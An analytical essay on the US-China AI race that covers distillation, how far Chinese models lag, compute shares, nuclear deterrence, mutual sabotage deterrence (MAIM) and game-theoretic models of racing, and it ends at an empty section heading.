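The most contested way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. In a paper published in May, Anthropic argued that if Washington stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Anthropic sells the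 product it wants protected, and it published the paper while Congress was debating rules on these issues. But it also implicitly concedes that copying and access to American chips now deprive the United States of a good part of its potential lead.

How much distillation helps is unknown. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on one popular index since autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the leader having already shown which direction works, or Chinese developers training hard on the kinds of task the index covers.

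Copying a leader's outputs may also have limits. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of the target, but the leading models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible mechanism is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so a copier has few good examples to learn from. If so, a leader can keep its advantage in the most dangerous skills for longer than in ordinary ones.

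Theft avoids this problem, because a stolen model has all the capabilities of the original. Insiders are a risk. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Staff who change jobs legally also take knowledge with them, including knowledge of which expensive ideas failed.

Open models spread progress without theft. When Moonshot publishes a model that anyone can download, every other Chinese laboratory can build on it the same week. This makes it hard to hold China back by targeting one company. Gul notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025.

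Followers can also save money by skipping many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. In one recent year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the following summer and judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out roughly six months before GLM-5.2.

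### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates made in 2026 of how far behind Chinese models are range from about six weeks to eight months, partly because they use different measures. For Kimi K3 alone, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strong. Epoch's index estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, so easy tests count for less.

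Developers' own results are even more selective. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. On a hard mathematics benchmark outside that list, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

CAISI tried to avoid this problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks with questions that no developer could have trained on, and found a lag of about eight months. In hacking, the gap appears to have narrowed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes tests by the British institute in which recent open models matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The models in those tests came out before Kimi K3.

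Figures given as percentages are harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A 3% gap could mean a lag of a year or a week, depending on whether the best score on the test rises by 3% a year or 3% a week.

A lag in months can also mislead, because it shrinks when the frontier speeds up, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on Epoch AI's index by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Since January 2026, Epoch AI estimates, the best open models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months. In late 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 points and Google's Gemini 3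 Pro scored 154, a gap of nine points, and the average gap between open and closed models since then has been eight. The comparisons are not identical, but together they suggest that the gap in points has hardly changed. The lag is shorter because the frontier is moving faster.

If that is right, the forces that widen the lead and the forces that close it have roughly cancelled out since late 2025, though a year is a short time to judge by.

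All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may take longer than that to reach today's frontier. From the trend up to July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in about March 2027, eleven months after its release. Unreleased models widen the gap further. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

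The latest figure for the lag is Raschka's 93 days. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could grow to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### How much compute does China have?

The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock of leading AI chips, measured by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. Five of those American companies together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

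The 5% figure probably understates the share of chips that Chinese developers can use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026), it covers chips that appear to have been sold to companies based in mainland China and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a separate estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000. The world total is about 20 million. Adding the middle figure raises China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest raises it to about 13%.

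Renting is a bigger unknown. Chinese companies can legally rent American chips through cloud services, and the providers do not publish how much they sell to these companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end would add about two-thirds to what Chinese companies own legally, and the high end would far exceed what they own.

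Counting in H100-equivalents compares chips by their peak number of operations per second, but as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, memory and software also affect how useful a chip is. These totals would overstate the usefulness of a Chinese chip with a high peak speed but too little memory.

China's domestic chip production is unlikely to catch up soon. An analysis that Anthropic cited in its May paper expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage. This suggests that copying and efficiency can make up for a lot of missing hardware, at least until AI does most of the research.

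### Does adoption matter more than invention?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as machine tools and electricity shift power towards the countries that spread them through the whole economy, whoever invented them. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, in large part because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machinery in one industry after another. Ding disputes the assumption, made in most of the debate about leads, that the country with the best model gains the most.

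China's policy fits this view. Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost manufacturing, health care and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could become much more productive this way even if its best models and chips lag, and could then use the gains to improve both. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a similar process, in which open models and industrial use reinforce each other. Price helps too. CAISI found that, across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 cost from 53% less to 41% more than the cheapest comparable American model and was the better value on five.

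In Sytsma's equations, income depends on AI quality multiplied by deployment once capital has adjusted, so a country whose AI is half as good but twice as widely deployed is just as rich. That country also learns more from use. But Sytsma never simulated such a case. In every run, the country with the better technology starts with at least as much AI deployed as its rival.

Past technologies are an imperfect guide here because inventions such as the dynamo could not design their own successors. If AI comes to do most AI research, its inventor can use it to develop better AI, an advantage that early adopters of electricity never had to compete against. AGI might also spread with less help from trained engineers, since it could do much of the installation itself, and a country's work on adoption would then be worth less.

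Adoption also requires chips. Running AI in every factory and hospital takes a great deal of computing power, and in Sytsma's model a country cannot benefit from AI that it lacks the hardware to run. If China remains short of chips, it will have to choose between using them to run AI in its factories and using them to train the next model.

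## Could the leader overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

For most of history, a country that grew much richer than its neighbour could build a larger army and defeat it. Nuclear weapons weakened that advantage, because a state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet no country can safely invade it. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in the collection that Kreps and colleagues wrote for RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

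Fearon compares a war between ordinary armies to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country defending its survival may outbid a strong one. An AI-driven boom would therefore give the leader little power over a nuclear-armed rival unless the leader could also take away the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack.

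### Four routes to dominance

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive because an enemy doesn't know where they are. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues review fear that advanced AI could find them. An attacker would still have to destroy almost all of them at once. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden launchers and an attack on any one of them works 99% of the time. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each attack works 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would not know whether 99% or 99.9% was right.

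The rival would also respond. It could put out decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where foreign navies can't follow. It could take some of these steps within days, while the attacker would probably need years to build enough new sensors and weapons, even if AI designed them overnight. But the quickest responses are also dangerous, because crews who expect an attack at any moment are more likely to launch by mistake.

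A missile shield would let the leader survive retaliation without having to prevent it. President Reagan proposed one in 1983, and more than forty years later no country can stop a large nuclear attack. Fearon expects decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably to defeat even much better defences. Other weapons, such as Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo, would avoid the shield. But countermeasures take time too. Russia did not unveil Poseidon until 2018, sixteen years after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. Fearon shows that a rival would have many possible answers to a shield, but he says less about whether a rival without advanced AI could build them in time if the leader's research and factories ran ten times faster than its own.

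Hacking could be the quickest way to neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. AI might disable the systems that carry launch orders, or damage the weapons themselves. The main defence is an air gap, meaning that critical computers have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI could not reliably cross one. But Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, got into a plant with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick.

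Still, Stuxnet took years to prepare and damaged a single plant. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to get into many separate systems, stay hidden in all of them and have every attack work on the same day. Fearon also points out that cutting communications does only temporary damage. The attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

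The remaining route is industrial output, such as millions of drones from automated factories. That could be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons, but the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and has failed to make it give up its own. Output might matter more for building sensors and interceptors. An economy 100 times richer than its rival could perhaps build interceptors faster than the rival built missiles. In Sytsma's economic model, however, even an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to create a gap that large, which would give the rival a long warning.

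These estimates assume that AI has to work through factories, sensors and armies, but Rendall and colleagues mention the view that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if we may imagine a superintelligence having any power we like, no policy makes sense, not even racing, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

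A lead of a few months looks too short to overpower a nuclear-armed rival by any method that needs new hardware, and relying on a cyberattack alone would be an enormous gamble. If the leader got ten years ahead, there would be much less reason to be confident that nuclear deterrence would hold.

### Would being first help in an ordinary war?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers can still fight each other over places that neither would risk its cities for. Weisiger argues that even in these wars the first country with military AGI would gain less than people assume, partly because intelligence can't remove chance. If a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, even the cleverest attacker will choose the guarded road half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a similar gamble, because a quicker French and British response could have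 cut off the attacking army.

Speed has limits as well. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides answered with jamming and nets. An army that relied on AI-controlled drones would lose many of them, so its advantage would depend on how fast its factories could replace them. AI might also help the side that is hiding. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and his RAND colleagues advise the American military to use AI for deception, among other things.

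Weisiger adds that AI well short of AGI could give armies much of the benefit of faster decisions. A rival a few months behind would then already have most of that benefit. This argument is persuasive for two modern armies, but much less so for a country whose forces are decades out of date, and Weisiger expects AI to widen that gap further.

### A rival may act on fear alone

A state that expects to be overpowered may attack even if its fears are wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. He examines the danger of preventive attack, in which a state uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers.

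Miles Brundage, another contributor, fears that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Governments had years during the Cold War to work out how to manage such crises, but he thinks AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether the AI race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. But many leaders may not. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They also note, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might take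 that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

China may also have a practical reason not to attack American laboratories. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and make better use of it. An attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. This reason would disappear if Chinese leaders came to think the United States could pull ahead too quickly for anyone to copy it.

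Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the debate in the collection, considers the same danger and reaches the unusual conclusion that the riskiest period is the one before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster development would shorten this period, and that AGI itself might then steady relations by helping governments foresee how a rival would react to a move such as a blockade.

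Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress, for instance from published test results and the size of data centres. A race gives them reasons to hide this information, and she concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. If they hide their progress, going faster shortens the time they spend guessing but leaves less time to correct a wrong guess, so her argument supports openness more than speed.

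### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who told President Trump that America must win the AI war. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would sabotage the project first, and because every government would know this, none would dare to make a bid for dominance.

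The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Sabotage would start small, perhaps by covertly spoiling a training run, and become more severe if the rival carried on. Each step would warn the rival that worse could follow.

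For this to work, each side has to know roughly how far the other has got. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies can find this out because security at most AI laboratories is lax. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. METR's work at Anthropic supports this doubt, because even with access to internal data, METR's staff could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up.

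The spies would also have to work quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. They answer that most projections have this taking months to years.

The projects also have to stay vulnerable. Large data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground takes three to five times as long. But Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the rationality of deterring ASI* thinks cyberattacks would disable data centres for days or weeks at most. Hendrycks and Khoja point to blocking the supply of advanced chips for months or years,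 which is slower but more lasting.

A laboratory deliberately left vulnerable to Chinese intelligence may also be vulnerable to criminals, and Brundage argues that the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most capable systems out of criminal hands. American companies own most of the likely targets, and they have little reason to leave their property exposed for the sake of strategic stability.

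The sides also need some shared idea of what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at AI research that runs without people, while allowing research in which AI helps people. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack, which everyone would notice. A company could automate a little more of its research each month without any single step seeming to justify a war.

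Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how devastating it would have to be. This example is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while even people inside the company might not notice a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of research done by AI.

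A further objection is that sabotage may be too mild a punishment to deter a country from continuing its AI project. The country would lose the project by stopping anyway, so it has little reason not to continue when there is some chance of avoiding sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would also have to spend heavily on protection and would face worse attacks as it continued. That strengthens the deterrent, but it also increases the risk of war if the country refuses to back down.

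Mazarr warns that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because both sides would always have to be ready to strike first. He argues that the Cold War never became open war because neither side could gain by striking first. He prefers a formal promise not to attack each other's AI projects, combined with better intelligence and well-protected, widely spread data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. A forecaster who expects governments to follow this advice should therefore expect little delay from sabotage.

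### How would preventive action change the dates?

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold:

1. China comes to expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70%).
2. China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

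Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months. But step 2 already includes a six-month delay, so his figures, taken literally, imply a 42% chance of one (0.7 × 0.6). The extra 17 percentage points cover futures in which the United States is delayed but refuses to give in, and in those futures the conflict is most likely to escalate. All three inputs are one analyst's judgement, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing which assumptions it depends on.

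The chance of a six-month delay depends heavily on whether China believes in a decisive prize. If Fearon's argument persuaded Chinese leaders and the probability that they hold this belief fell from 70% to 20%, the chance of a six-month delay would fall from 42% to 12% without any change in the technology.

A long delay to American AI might also delay the world's first superintelligence only briefly. If China were three months behind and kept going, it might build superintelligence about three months after the United States would have, even if American laboratories stayed shut for two years. It could take somewhat longer if it had been relying on copying American models. Both countries would have to stop for the world's delay to be much longer. Delaney thinks they plausibly would, because if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits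 on American AI.

Suppose a forecaster who ignores sabotage gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2032. If there is a 25% chance that conflict delays everyone by two years, the chance by the end of 2032 falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%. With a 42% chance of the same delay, it falls to 52%. The dates and the two-year delay are only examples. The forecast for AGI might change less, because the proposed trigger for an attack is fully automated AI research, and a system that can do that may already count as AGI.

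The threat of attack could slow AI development even if nobody carried it out. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one takes two. A country that insisted on moving its computers underground before developing its AI further would lose more time than it would from most cyberattacks.

But fear of losing a decisive prize can also make a country hurry. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the winner takes everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other can. A forecaster who assumes the prize is decisive therefore has to allow for some governments that would rush, which could bring AGI sooner, and others that might attack the leader's project, which could delay it by years.

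## How does belief in a first-mover prize push states to speed up?

Two governments can end up racing even if both want only to be safe. When one takes a step to protect itself, the other feels less safe and responds, which seems to confirm the first government's original fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. It is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A coastal fort is clearly defensive because it can't be used to invade, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model to find weaknesses in its own country's power grid or in a rival's.

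Rendall and colleagues also write that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A government therefore has to guess how far its rival has got. It wastes money if it guesses too high, but it could lose its independence if it guesses too low and the prize for coming first is as large as advocates of racing believe. Assuming the worst and speeding up can therefore seem like the cautious choice.

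### A game for two countries

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race with four numbers. Two countries each choose a hasty or cautious pace without knowing the other's choice. The hasty pace takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is whatever it can still gain by adopting the winner's technology.

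Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. A cautious country facing a hasty one wins with probability x, which is below one half. Haste by either country costs both of them c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI or going to war over it. What a country gains by hurrying while its rival is cautious, before counting the danger, is

gain from haste = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

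Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. A country that hurries alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. The table shows what a country can expect from each combination of choices.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
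| Hasty | Cautious | 66 | 51 |
| Cautious | Hasty | 34 | 19 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival hurries. Both countries therefore hurry and get 50 each, although both would have got 60 if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious won't solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise.

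When c is 25, a country prefers caution if its rival is cautious, since 60 beats 51, but it prefers to hurry if its rival hurries, since 35 beats 19. Mutual caution and mutual haste are now both stable, which game theorists call a coordination game. Each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these numbers, caution has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will also be cautious is above 16 ÷ 25, or 64%. If c were 100, that threshold would be 16%.

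A government acts on the prize it believes exists, which may differ from the real one. In the next table, only the believed value of A changes.

| Believed A | Gain from haste | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | Mutual caution is stable | Mutual caution is stable |
| 100 | 16 | Both hurry | Mutual caution is stable |
| 150 | 26 | Both hurry | Both hurry |

If c is 10, a briefing that convinces both governments that the prize is worth 100 instead of 60 is enough to start a race, even if the technology hasn't changed. Fear of losing has the same effect as hope of winning, because only the difference between A and B matters. Lowering B from 20 to 5 increases the gain from haste as much as raising A from 100 to 115. A country that expects to copy the winner's system within months has a high B and less reason to hurry. A country also has less reason to hurry if haste would barely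 improve its chances of winning, for instance because it can't get more chips. If x is 0.45, the gain from haste falls from 16 to 4.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, one believer can be enough to start a race. Suppose c is 10 and one government thinks A is 100, while the other thinks it is only 60. The believer hurries whatever its rival does. The sceptic would accept mutual caution, but against a rival that hurries it expects 30 from hurrying and 22 from caution, so it hurries too. The believer then sees its rival racing and concludes that the rival also believes in the prize.

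That result depends on the questionable assumption that once one country hurries, the other can hurry without adding to the danger. If haste by both countries raised c from 10 to 20, the sceptic would expect only 20 from hurrying and would stay cautious. Abraham and colleagues mention this among the assumptions that future work could change. The assumption matters because the usual argument for joining a race is that someone else has already created the risk.

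### Does a short timeline make haste more tempting?

AGI will take years of decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play in rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim benefits such as revenue from ordinary AI. In the simplest version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is stable if

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (gain from haste − c) < extra interim benefit of caution per round

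Take c = 10 again, so that hurrying alone is worth 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose caution yields 2 more than haste in every round before that, perhaps because reliable products sell better. If p is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass without AGI, and caution yields an extra 18, which outweighs the 6. If p is 0.5, an average of one round passes without AGI, caution yields only an extra 2, and the country hurries. The two gains are equal at p = 0.75, or a 25% chance of AGI in each round.

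A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has more reason to race than one with the same goals that thinks it is far off. But this holds only while the gain from arriving in haste exceeds c. If c is 25, a country that arrives in haste ends up 9 worse off than one that arrives with caution. Suppose haste also adds 2 per round before AGI arrives, because quick releases win customers. When AGI is far off (p = 0.9), the country gains an extra 18 in total, which outweighs the loss of 9, so it hurries. When AGI is near (p = 0.5), it gains only 2 and is better off being cautious. A government that learns AGI is near could thus move towards haste or caution, depending on whether it worries more about losing or about an accident.

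Real governments can also change course when they see what a rival is doing. In another version of the game, each country stays cautious until the other hurries, and then hurries for good. A country that breaks away now has an advantage for only one round, but has to live with the danger from then on. If caution and haste pay the same in the meantime, caution holds as long as

c > gain from haste × (1 − p)

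With c = 10 and p = 0.5, the left-hand side is 10 and the right-hand side is 8, so caution holds. It would have failed if the countries had been unable to react. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the chance that AGI arrives before it responds rises from 50% to 75%, and the right-hand side becomes 12. Caution then fails, so secrecy can start a race that openness would have prevented.

### The arrival date

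In all these versions, p stays the same however fast the countries go. Haste changes who gets AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives, so the game alone is not evidence that rivalry shortens timelines.

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 years. If haste raises the yearly chance to 15%, the expected wait falls to about 6.7 years, and the year by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived moves from the seventh to the fifth. The increase of five percentage points is made up, and the game gives no basis for estimating the true figure.

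In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. Since racing adds ten percentage points of growth a year, they both do better if both hold back once the effective yearly risk of disaster exceeds roughly 10%, but they may still race. Of these two patterns, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only holding back is stable when it is high. In between, either can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

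In that middle range, the same technology and the same risk could lead to two very different arrival dates. A forecaster who knew everything about chips and algorithms would still have to guess what the rivals expected of each other. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but think their model might also apply to the United States and China. They also find that holding back is harder when there is a delay between building an AI and releasing it, because a firm can gain a hidden lead before its rival responds.

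### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

Secrecy encourages haste in these games, but in an older model it discourages it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams that differ in their ability to build AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

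A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. Its score if a rival's AI works depends on its "enmity" toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Belief in a decisive prize amounts to high enmity, since a country that expects a winning rival to dominate it has little reason to welcome that rival's AI, even if the AI is safe.

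The table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when ability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The zeros depend on the range of ability. If it runs only from 0 to 1, two bitter rivals who know nobody's ability still face a 50% chance of disaster. But whatever the range, teams are never safer when they know something about ability than when they know nothing. When everyone's ability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a care level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A team that knows nobody's ability can't tell when the race is close, so it doesn't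 cut its precautions in response.

In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck through a number they call decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. They find that more decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions.

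They also find that learning about a rival's ability can have two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart in ability compete less, because the outcome is fairly clear, but those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, and it is safer for states to know each other's abilities than for each to know only its own.

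Belief in a first-mover prize complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that rivalry is steadier when governments can follow each other's progress. If officials think a few months will decide everything, published model scores that show the rival only months behind could make them more reckless. The same scores would probably do less harm if officials thought that chance and later effort would also affect the result.

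A country that is clearly behind may still take safety risks to get ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model when a state will use a new technology before it has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, it avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable state facing a bitter enemy may cut corners on safety to overtake it. A government that widens its lead to feel secure could therefore make its rival's programme more dangerous.

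### How people behave in a simulated race

People can play simplified versions of the AI race repeatedly to see what usually happens, which is impossible with the real one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 plays of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024. Teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, while a facilitator decides the results of their actions.

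In games where all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but those aiming for the most advanced AI often neglected it themselves until the last moment. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so players who had taken great risks to be first had to share the result.

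Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. This happened even though the players knew far more than most people about the dangers of AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, over half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

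The races in these games are weak evidence, because the designers built the game around a race and made companies pull ahead unless governments acted. The three facilitators helped create the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mainly students, academics, and people from think tanks and companies. A few games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Serving officials might behave differently, partly because their mistakes would have real consequences.

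The cheating is more informative because no rule required it, although a facilitator who asks players whether they want to cheat is suggesting the idea to them. The game also has a last turn. Abraham and colleagues note that if players know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma remain, the logic of the game leads them to betray each other from the start, since nobody can punish a betrayal in the final round. Relations between states have no scheduled end, but a government that expected AGI within months, and thought its arrival would settle everything, might think it was on the last turn.

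### Does racing defeat itself?

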